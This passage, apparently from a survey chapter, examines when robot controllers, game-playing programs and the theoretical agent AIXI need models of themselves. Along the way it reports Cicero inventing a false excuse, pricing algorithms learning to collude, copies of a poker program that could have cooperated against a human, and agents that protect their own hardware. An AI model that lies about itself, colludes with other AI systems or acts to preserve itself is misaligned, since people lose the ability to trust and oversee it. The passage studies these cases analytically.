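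Brooks's evidence was a series of mobile robots he called Creatures. Each consisted of layers that connected sensors to motors and ran at the same time. In one robot, the lowest layer moved it away from nearby objects, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the robot had no central store of knowledge and no planner. It could cross a room full of people because it reacted to each obstacle as it appeared.

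He also argued from evolution, which took far longer to produce animals that can move and survive in a changing world than to go from those animals to human language and reasoning. He inferred that movement and perception are the hard part of intelligence, and that the rest may be fairly simple once they are in place. He hypothesized more broadly that representation is the wrong building block for most of an intelligent system.

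The Delft drone's control network gives some support to Brooks's view that the world can serve as its own model. The network turns a description of the present moment directly into motor commands, and the drone flew faster than human champions. But the rest of the drone's software needs a model of the drone to produce that description, because the camera and motion sensor are often unreliable at high speed.

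The walking robot of Kumar and colleagues raises a deeper difficulty. Brooks wrote that the state of the world largely determines what a Creature does. That state includes the strength of a motor, but no single sensor reading reveals that strength. The robot has to combine half a second of evidence and keep the result, because the same leg position can call for different commands depending on the load.

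Brooks could reply that eight unlabelled numbers are not a representation in his sense. He was arguing against the kind of central, symbolic description that other AI researchers of the time gave their robots, and he denied that the numbers passing between his Creatures' layers counted as one. The walking robot is compatible with that view, but it still has a body model in the sense used here, because it contains usable information about its body.

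Brooks insisted on building and testing each layer of the Creatures in the real world, while the newer controllers (Swift, Ace, OpenAI's hand and the walking robot) all learned in simulators, which contain detailed models that engineers wrote. Explicit models may hinder a robot that has to react in milliseconds, but they were very useful for training these controllers.

### Which self-models control tasks favour

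A robot controller benefits from a model of its body when that body can change, though the model can be rough and can mix facts about the body with facts about the ground. A policy trained for one unchanging body, such as Swift's, can work without one.

Self-prediction helps when a robot has to commit to an action before it can see the result, as in the fighting game with delayed actions. Cully's robot uses it to choose which gait to test. Ace's policy receives the position and speed the robot's joints should reach at the end of their current movement, so it can plan the next movement from there.

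These tasks give a controller less reason to model its own strategy. Swift has no information about its opponent and flies as fast as it can even when it is far ahead. Ace varies its play to be harder to predict. It chooses at random among nine combinations of spin and direction, and it can select a serve for being different from its recent ones. Selecting serves this way requires a record of its own behaviour, but not an estimate of what the opponent has inferred from it.

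Situational awareness would not help any of these controllers do its task. Their inputs and rewards concern joints, gates, balls and ground, not the people who trained the system or could switch it off. A controller does not need to recognise that it has left training even when it moves from simulation to reality. With domain randomization, designers try to make the real world look like one more variation of the simulator, so a policy can succeed by treating both the same way. The task of a machine such as Carlsmith's robot butler would involve people, but for these robots people are at most opponents or obstacles.

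## Poker, Diplomacy and pricing: accounting for one's own strategy

A racing drone loses little if its rivals know exactly how it will fly. A poker player who bets only with strong cards wins much less once the others notice, because they fold whenever that player bets. Poker is a game of *imperfect information*, in which each player knows something the others don't. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so whether a move is good doesn't depend on what the player would have done in some other position.

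### How often to bluff

Suppose the pot contains 100 chips and only one bet remains. Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and Ben holds something in between. If Ann checks, they compare hands and the better hand wins the pot. If she bets 100, Ben can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding 100 chips of his own.

If Ben calls, he risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus Ann's bet. If a fraction b of her bets are bluffs, a call earns him an average of 200b − 100(1 − b), or 300b − 100. This is zero when b is one third. If Ann bluffs more than that, he should always call, and if she bluffs less, he should always fold.

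Ann bets all her strong hands, so she reaches one third by betting half of her weak ones. The table gives her average winnings if Ben knows her strategy and replies as well as he can.

| Ann's play with a weak hand | Ben's best reply to a bet | Ann's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets | Fold | 50 |
| Bets half the time | Either | 75 |
| Always bets | Call | 50 |

How often Ann should bluff with a weak hand depends on what she would have done with a strong one. If she usually checked her strong hands to set a trap, most of her bets would be bluffs, and Ben would call them all.

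Ann could win just as much without thinking about any of this if someone told her to bet every strong hand and toss a coin to decide whether to bet each weak one. A program can likewise balance its bets either by working out during play what its own strategy reveals or by acquiring balanced habits in training. The best-known poker programs work it out during play.

### Pluribus plans for hands it does not hold

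Most poker programs aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the example, the equilibrium is for Ann to bluff with half her weak hands and for Ben to call half her bets. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates sides cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

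Six-player poker offers no such guarantee, so Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, aimed only to beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of the game. Their program, Pluribus, computed a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called *counterfactual regret*, and then chose actions with higher totals more often. Computing the strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144.

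To save memory, the rough strategy treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. After the first round of betting, Pluribus searches for a more precise strategy for its current situation. AlphaZero's kind of search would fail here. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program calculates the value of each throw against an opponent who throws each shape a third of the time. Every throw then has a value of zero, so the program might always throw rock, and a real opponent would switch to paper. To prevent this, Pluribus's search lets every player continue with either the rough strategy or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided plan does badly against at least one of these four strategies.

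Pluribus also tracks how likely it was to reach the current situation with each of the 1,326 hands it could hold. It works out what it would do with each hand, balances its strategy across all of them, and only then looks up the action for the hand it has.

This record is an own-strategy model because it changes if Pluribus's earlier betting strategy changes, and Pluribus uses it to choose its bets. In the small example, suppose Ann's earlier play means she would now hold a strong hand two thirds of the time instead of half. She should then bluff with every weak hand, so that exactly a third of her bets are bluffs. If her record were false, she would bluff at the wrong frequency.

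Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet that sets the stakes) per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the result is statistically significant but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Players kept the same aliases throughout the first experiment so that the professionals could study the program's habits, but Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to its opponents.

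### ReBeL and the referee

AlphaZero learns a value for each position, but a poker situation has no single value if the description covers only the cards and the bets. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, a program that solves this problem by adding the players' beliefs to the description.

They explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card. The referee checks the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the announced probabilities for that card. Everyone can then update their beliefs about both players' cards.

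For example, suppose Ann announces that she will bet always with a strong hand and half the time with a weak one. If the referee announces a bet, the chance that her hand is weak falls from one half to one third, because she bets half as often with weak hands as with strong ones. Ann and Ben both make this calculation, so Ann works out what Ben has learned from her bet.

The game with the referee is strategically the same as the original if each player knows the other's strategy. It has no private information, since both players know the betting so far and the same 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player could hold. Brown and colleagues call the betting and these probabilities together a *public belief state*. ReBeL learns values for such states by self-play and uses them in its search, much as AlphaZero does with board positions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*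 (2026) points out that a value network needs these beliefs as input, because the betting history alone does not determine a value.

Chess has no hidden information to form beliefs about, so ReBeL reduces to an algorithm similar to AlphaZero, which does not need to model what its moves reveal.

When ReBeL plays a stranger, the assumption that everyone knows everyone's strategy is false. If ReBeL guessed the opponent's strategy and played the best reply to it, the opponent could exploit that reply. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player throws scissors. In equilibrium, each player throws rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. If a program calculated that its opponent would throw rock 40.01 per cent of the time and paper 39.99 per cent, its best reply would be to throw paper every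 time, and an opponent who knew this would always throw scissors. To avoid this problem, the designers used the fact that ReBeL's search improves its strategies over many rounds. They had ReBeL pick one of those rounds at random and act as if everyone were using that round's strategies. They proved that, with an accurate value network, the resulting play is close to an equilibrium on average in two-player zero-sum games.

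ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading specialist, and won an average of 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 69 thousandths on that estimate. Its model of its own strategy describes what an opponent who knew that strategy would infer. This is the right thing to guard against in the worst case, but it does not describe what Kim actually thought. He may have had quite wrong ideas about how ReBeL bluffs, and ReBeL would not have detected them.

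### Stratego without a model of the opponent

The method of listing every hand a player could hold does not work in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's Flag. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both and remove the weaker. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many to give each one a probability.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, avoids the problem by doing no search and building no explicit model of its opponent. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learned to play instead. Simple self-play can cycle between strategies, as when a program learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock. DeepNash's training penalises it for moving away from a reference policy, which makes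 the learning settle. The policy it settles on becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. For small games this provably leads to an equilibrium, and in Stratego it led to a policy that was hard for opponents to predict.

DeepNash's policy bluffs. In one game, it chased a Colonel, a strong piece, with a Scout, one of the weakest. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal, the strongest piece, and attacked it with the Spy, which can capture a Marshal. The opponent lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues use words such as "deception" for convenience, and Guinness reports in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that they think such words may refer to mental states the program cannot have.

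DeepNash's input contains some information about what its opponent can know. For each of DeepNash's own pieces, it includes the probability that the piece is of each type, based on the rules and what both players have seen. Early in the game, a hidden piece that has moved one square could be any of 33 movable pieces, so the probability that it is the Marshal is about 3 per cent. A human who saw that piece chasing a Colonel would put the probability much higher, because players seldom take such a risk with a Scout. DeepNash's input stays at 3 per cent because the calculation ignores both players' strategies. If DeepNash began to bluff twice as often, these probabilities would not change, so they do not model its own strategy. The network might still estimate internally what its habits reveal, but its designers included no part for this and its training did not require one.

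DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and placed third in its rankings. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues argue that these results overstate its strength. Most top players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know that they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

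Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, with less than $8,000 of computing. They estimate DeepNash cost at least $3 million to train. Over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. The researchers told Niemeijer the program would not adapt to him and paid him extra for each win. This makes the match a much better test of whether a person can exploit the program than DeepNash's games on Gravon or AlphaStar's anonymous matches.

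Ataraxos searches by playing out each candidate move against many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, which a *belief network* predicts. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it predicts which pieces Ataraxos would have in the opponent's place. It therefore contains knowledge of Ataraxos's own policy, but Ataraxos uses it to infer the opponent's pieces, not to estimate what its own moves reveal. Ataraxos keeps its bluffs balanced by letting the search adjust the learned policy only slightly. When the researchers removed this restriction, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, fell from 2,218 to 1,733. They attribute the fall to the search exploiting peculiarities of Ataraxos's own network that other opponents do not share.

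Without search, Ataraxos was rated 2,095, so most of its strength came from what its network had learned in training. Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, provides more direct evidence. Without search or a belief network, Ataraxos played 50 games of Barrage against each of three two-time world champions and won all three series. The closest was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins and 21 losses.

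Two other games show that neither method is necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain self-play for an online war game in which players cannot see the whole map. The program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman player of a form of chess with hidden pieces. Obscuro relies on search during the game and a borrowed chess evaluation function.

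### Cicero's plans and its excuses

In these games a player reveals its strategy only through its moves, but in Diplomacy players also talk. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe. They negotiate in private, with no obligation to keep their promises, and then write secret orders that all take effect at once.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiated in ordinary English. A planning component predicted the other players' orders from the board and the conversation so far, then chose orders for Cicero that would do well against them. To write each message, a language model received the orders chosen for Cicero and a set of orders for the recipient. If Cicero planned to help Italy attack Turkey, it could therefore propose the attack and offer the help it planned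 to give. Other software removed messages that were nonsensical or did not fit the plan.

Cicero thus had a usable record of its own next move. It also had a partial model of its own strategy, because it predicted Italy's orders from a conversation that included its own promises to Italy. But it evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn and did not model how breaking a promise would affect later turns. The planner could also change the move after a message had gone out, so even a promise that matched the plan when it was sent could turn out to be false.

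Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. This is strong play but doesn't show that Cicero could beat the best humans.

Cicero's statements about itself were much less reliable than its statements about its orders. In *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a technical fault that took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had learned from messages by human players, who might well give that excuse. The plan it received accurately recorded where its armies were going but didn't mention servers, so it had no usable information about why it had been away.

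### Prices that punish

Pricing seems to require a firm to consider how rivals will interpret its behaviour. If two shops both charge high prices, either could gain customers with a discount, and the threat of a price war may be all that stops them. Economists call such an arrangement *collusion*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes its algorithmic form as independent pricing programs learning to keep prices above the competitive level.

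In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that sold similar products and set their prices at the same time in each round. Each firm used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. A firm could choose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. The programs exchanged no messages and began with no knowledge of the market. They tried prices at random, but less often as they learned.

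In the main version, each item cost 1 to produce. Firms that competed normally would charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs settled between these prices, and their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their former level over the next several rounds. The brief price war generally made the first cut unprofitable.

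Each table contains a prediction of the program's own behavior, because its profit estimate for a price depends on what the program will charge afterwards. The table also records the program's own last price, to which the rival reacts. But no entry estimates what the rival has inferred about the program's strategy. The program learns that discounts lead to low profits just as a robot learns that a gap is too wide to jump.

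Economists disagree about how far this experiment's result applies to real markets. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take a shop more than a thousand years, although a firm could train its program in a simulation first. The result also depends on the program's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found prices much closer to the competitive level when each program updated its estimates for every price it could have charged, instead of only the one it did charge. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that such programs may reach high prices because they explore too little, rather than because they have learned to punish discounts.

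Evidence from real markets is indirect. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in how they set prices, and could not see what the software had learned. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models also reached high prices in a simulated market. Such models may know a good deal about themselves, but Calvano and colleagues' tables reached high prices without that knowledge.

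### When a program needs to model its own strategy

When players hide information or choose simultaneously, and opponents can learn each other's habits, a good strategy must account for what it reveals. A program needs to represent what its strategy reveals only if it works out a new strategy during play, as Pluribus and ReBeL do. If training has removed every habit that opponents could exploit, the program can follow the strategy it learned.

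The second approach requires a huge amount of practice. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, and Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to suit problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". A negotiator who meets a new rival only once has no such simulator, and would have more reason to work out during the negotiation what an offer reveals to the rival.

Even a very good model of a program's own strategy can fall far short of situational awareness. Pluribus's model consists of probabilities for poker hands. These would be the same if a person did the calculations on paper, and they contain no information about Brown and Sandholm or the server on which the program runs.

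Pluribus might nevertheless have gained from having more information about itself. When five copies of it played against one professional, Brown and Sandholm could rule out deliberate collusion among the copies because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are. A player that recognised the other four as copies of itself could have predicted their strategies exactly and cooperated with them against the human.

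## AIXI: a general agent that leaves itself out of its world

Unlike Pluribus, which can play only poker, AIXI is meant to do well in any environment that a computer program could simulate, such as a board game, a market or a planet. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined this theoretical agent in 2000. AIXI does not represent itself as part of any of these environments. Nobody can build it, but it shows how general an agent can be, in theory, without a model of itself.

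### The decision rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn t, AIXI outputs an action aₜ and receives a *percept* eₜ, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a rule for choosing the action that amounts to this:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

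- The last turn that AIXI plans for is m, so rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until then.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability that AIXI gives to the percepts e₁ to eₘ if the actions are a₁ to aₘ. For turns before t, these are the percepts and actions that have already occurred.
- Each Σ adds up the results for every percept that could come next.
- Each max selects the best action for a later turn, given the percepts received by then.
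- The argmax at the front selects the best action for the present turn.

Suppose AIXI can either take 5 points now or pick up a key that would let it open a box containing 10 points on the next turn. To value the key, AIXI takes the max over its possible actions on the next turn. That max is 10 points, from opening the box, so AIXI picks up the key.

The probabilities come from a weighted sum over possible environments:

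ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here ν is one possible environment, and ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability of the percepts in that environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate, or at least approach from below. K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple hypotheses without ruling out complicated ones.

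For example, suppose a 10-bit program describes a button that always gives a point, and a 12-bit program describes one that gives a point half the time. AIXI starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the first program. If the first three presses each give a point, the odds rise to 32 to 1, because that result has a probability of only one eighth under the second program. If the fourth press gives nothing, AIXI rules out the first program.

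No computer can follow this rule exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer, and no program can work that out in every case. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses guaranteed to settle on AIXI's action. A version that gets within a chosen margin of the best possible reward is limit-computable, though nobody could tell when the guesses had settled.

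AIXI's generality also has limits. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions perfectly, but generally not the results of actions it doesn't take. MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. Orseau showed that AIXI does not eventually become optimal in every computable environment.

### A player outside the game

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, calls such a player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in.

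Emmy has problems that Alexei does not. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it, let alone compare many such models as AIXI does. She will also take only one action, and her decision is a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means for another action to have been better.

AlphaZero is outside its board in the same way, but its board contains no computers. AIXI's environment could contain a computer, a robot arm attached to it and a filing cabinet full of documents about AIXI. AIXI could learn how the arm moves, which would give it a body model. It also has a form of self-prediction, since its decision rule works out its later actions. But it has no hypothesis in which that computer chooses its actions. Like the man with amnesia who reads about Brad Pitt, it could know a lot about the computer without connecting the information to itself.

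AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself for two reasons. First, every environment in its sum receives actions from outside and returns percepts, so none of them describes how the actions are chosen. Second, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out, AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the sum, so none of them can contain an exact AIXI.

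### The anvil problem

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this omission would be fatal. *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". His argument imagines a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, and we can set it out in five steps:

1. An anvil could crush the computer.
2. In all of AIXI's hypotheses, the environment can affect AIXI only by sending it percepts.
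3. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action on every later turn, even if the latest percept shows an anvil landing on the computer.
4. AIXI therefore cannot represent the anvil as something that would stop it from choosing or change how it chooses.
5. Since it cannot represent this danger, it has no reason to avoid the anvil and will eventually drop it.

The first four steps are sound, but the fifth does not follow. AIXI does not run experiments for their own sake. It drops the anvil only if it expects at least as much reward from that as from any other action, and it might expect less for reasons unrelated to its own computation.

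Engineers could give it such a reason by attaching sensors that reduce its reward when something hits the casing. If a light knock loses it 1 point and a harder one loses it 5, a simple hypothesis is that heavier blows lose it more. AIXI would then avoid the anvil, much as a child who has bumped their head avoids larger bumps. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about the argument, one speaker objects that once AIXI has smashed itself, "it's rather late to start dishing out punishments". This objection applies to learning from the anvil itself, but not to learning from light knocks. Sensors are less help with dangers that have no mild form. A fault that gradually erases AIXI's memory, for example, might not reduce its reward, and AIXI would remain confident that its memory was intact.

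*Anvil Problem* also mentions a proposal to redefine how AIXI treats actions it would not have chosen. Suppose that engineers briefly interfere with the computer, so that the arm moves left when AIXI's rule selects right. Standard AIXI treats the movement as its own action and learns nothing about the computer from it. A modified AIXI could recalculate what it would have chosen and compare that with what its camera shows. It could then learn that tampering with the computer stops the arm from following its choices, and infer that crushing the computer might do so permanently. It would protect the computer, but would still have no hypothesis that its choices come from the computer.

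### Percepts that stop

AIXI does have hypotheses in which its percepts end. Each hypothesis is in effect a program, and a program can get stuck before it produces the next percept. The probabilities of the possible percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if the two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, their sum is 0.1 short of 1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with zero reward, so an agent can avoid death without explicitly representing it.

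*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The perilous action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the perilous one, so the agent should choose the safe action.

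However, if we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −2 and the perilous one −1/3, so the agent should now choose the perilous one. Unlike in most reinforcement learning problems, subtracting the same number from every reward changes which policy is best here, because death still has a value of zero. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

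AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the more risks it survives, even if the danger is real. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10 per cent chance of death on every turn. If AIXI survives 20 turns, the probability it gives the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 11 per cent. Only AIXI's death could count as evidence for that hypothesis, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. But if it avoids a cliff altogether, it can go on believing that the cliff may be deadly.

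This account weakens the fourth step of the anvil argument, because AIXI can represent something that works like death. But it does not ensure that AIXI expects to die when the anvil lands. A program whose percepts stop at that point needs extra bits to specify the ending, and nothing in AIXI's past supports that ending. Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation. This agent would have no reason to seek an ending, though they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify its pessimism.

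The anvil problem therefore shows that AIXI might destroy itself because it lacks a hypothesis, not that it must.

### Predicting one's own actions

Other theorists have tried to put the agent back into its world. Orseau and Ring went furthest in 2012 with a model in which the agent is some of the bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe, the most extreme of their models. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

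A simpler change, called Joint AIXI, predicts the agent's own actions and its percepts with a single set of hypotheses. In the test environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. Almost any learner should master this environment, but for at least one sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. For standard AIXI, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

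This proof does not show that Joint AIXI would fail in practice. It requires an adversary to choose actions that no program could generate and that Joint AIXI might never choose itself. Scaling up Joint AIXI's probabilities so that they sum to one also allows it to learn any deterministic environment.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps separate hypotheses about its environment and about its own policy. As Meulemans and colleagues describe it, the agent assigns a probability to each policy it might be following and updates these probabilities as it observes its own actions. It then works out how much reward would follow each possible action if it afterwards behaved as predicted, and picks the action with the most reward.

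Suppose Self-AIXI must choose between 5 points and the key. If it predicts only a 40 per cent chance that it will open the box, the key is worth 4 points, so it takes the 5. As it observes itself making good choices elsewhere, it gives more weight to policies that choose well. Once the predicted chance of opening the box exceeds 50 per cent, it takes the key. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead and predicts its own later actions, much as MuZero's network learns to predict what its search will choose.

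Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI if certain assumptions hold, including that its hypotheses contain the policy it actually follows. That last assumption is hard to guarantee because the policy depends on the agent's predictions about itself, so adding the policy to the hypotheses can change those predictions, and therefore the policy.

### Grains of truth

Game theorists had already encountered this circularity among players who try to predict each other. A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set. AIXI's hypotheses fail this test because they don't include AIXI itself, so two AIXIs that meet may never learn to predict each other.

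Prediction is difficult here because a program can query a perfect predictor about whether its own output will be 1, then do the opposite of what was predicted. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be correct. A *reflective oracle* avoids this contradiction by answering questions about probabilities and sometimes answering at random. If the program queries whether it will output 1 more than half the time, the oracle can answer "yes" half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the oracle may answer at random.

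In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) used such oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. In a known game that repeats forever, players with these beliefs come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Players in unknown games can do the same if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a time.

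Wyeth and colleagues also applied the construction to Self-AIXI, which gave it consistent beliefs that include its own policy. All their strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them ever more closely, but they still require unlimited computation.

Even when Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are consistent, they stay separate from its beliefs about the world. Watching an anvil crush a computer like its own would not change the probabilities it assigns to the policies it might be following.

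### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole *universes*, which generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent therefore updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as after percepts. If an action had a probability of 0.9 in one universe and 0.3 in another, taking it triples the odds of the first universe relative to the second.

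An agent's own choice can then be evidence about other agents. Two AI systems may behave alike because developers made them from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. If the agent chooses to cooperate, it becomes more likely that a similar agent will cooperate too.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the clearest case, two copies of an agent choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that its twin will make the same choice, cooperating gives an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and defecting gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the probability of a matching choice is above 5/7.

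Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not affect its twin's and defecting earns more whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues instead use evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it has taken that action. They prefer it partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks that an agent should ignore evidence about things it cannot influence will not find these reasons persuasive.

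An agent that favours short descriptions will expect other agents to resemble it somewhat, without being told that they do. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program might take only a few more bits than describing a universe with one copy, while two unrelated programs of that length could take 1,000 more. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent always treats its own policy as carrying some information about its environment. They also constructed a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use that same predictor.

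Their theory also partly addresses Emmy's problem with choice. The agent has to give every action a probability above zero, because it could not predict the result of an action it was certain not to take.

The anvil is still a problem. Some of the agent's universes can describe its actions going wrong after the anvil lands. But when the agent plans all its future actions, it replaces its predictions about them with the policy it is evaluating, so it assumes, as AIXI does, that it will be able to carry out its plan. Self-AIXI's one-step rule does better because it uses the agent's predictions of what it will actually do. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will act at random after the anvil lands, it will expect less reward from dropping the anvil.

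### When a general agent needs a model of itself

AIXI is a definition, not a working program, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero in that respect, but it covers far more environments. It can learn and plan in any of them without representing its own computation, as long as the environment responds only to its actions. Handling many environments therefore does not in itself require a self-model.

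The real world responds to more than an agent's actions. Other agents may copy it or predict it, and accidents or people may damage its hardware, change its program or switch it off. A real agent also has limited computing power. AIXI would gain nothing from a faster computer, since by definition it already makes the best choice on every turn. A company's planning system might make better decisions next month if it bought more computing power today, but it would underestimate that benefit if it assumed its future decisions would be perfect anyway.

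Reward can then favour representing facts about an agent's own machinery, because those facts affect which action is best. A self-model is still not strictly necessary, because training or pain sensors can produce habits that protect the agent from familiar dangers. A self-model becomes more useful when the danger is new or when the agent has to decide whether to change its own hardware or program.

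## Game-playing methods in mathematics, computing and industry

AIXI can in theory handle any computable environment, but people have to turn a task into something like a game before AlphaZero or MuZero can work on it. The program needs a state to observe, a set of actions, a score, and a simulator or checker that lets it play many times. Reinforcement learning has been used in video compression, chip design and plasma control. Some of these systems use AlphaZero's or MuZero's tree search, while others share only the idea of learning by trial and error.

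### AlphaTensor's board game

A matrix is a grid of numbers. If we number the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix from left to right and top to bottom, multiplying matrices A and B gives a matrix C with these entries:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

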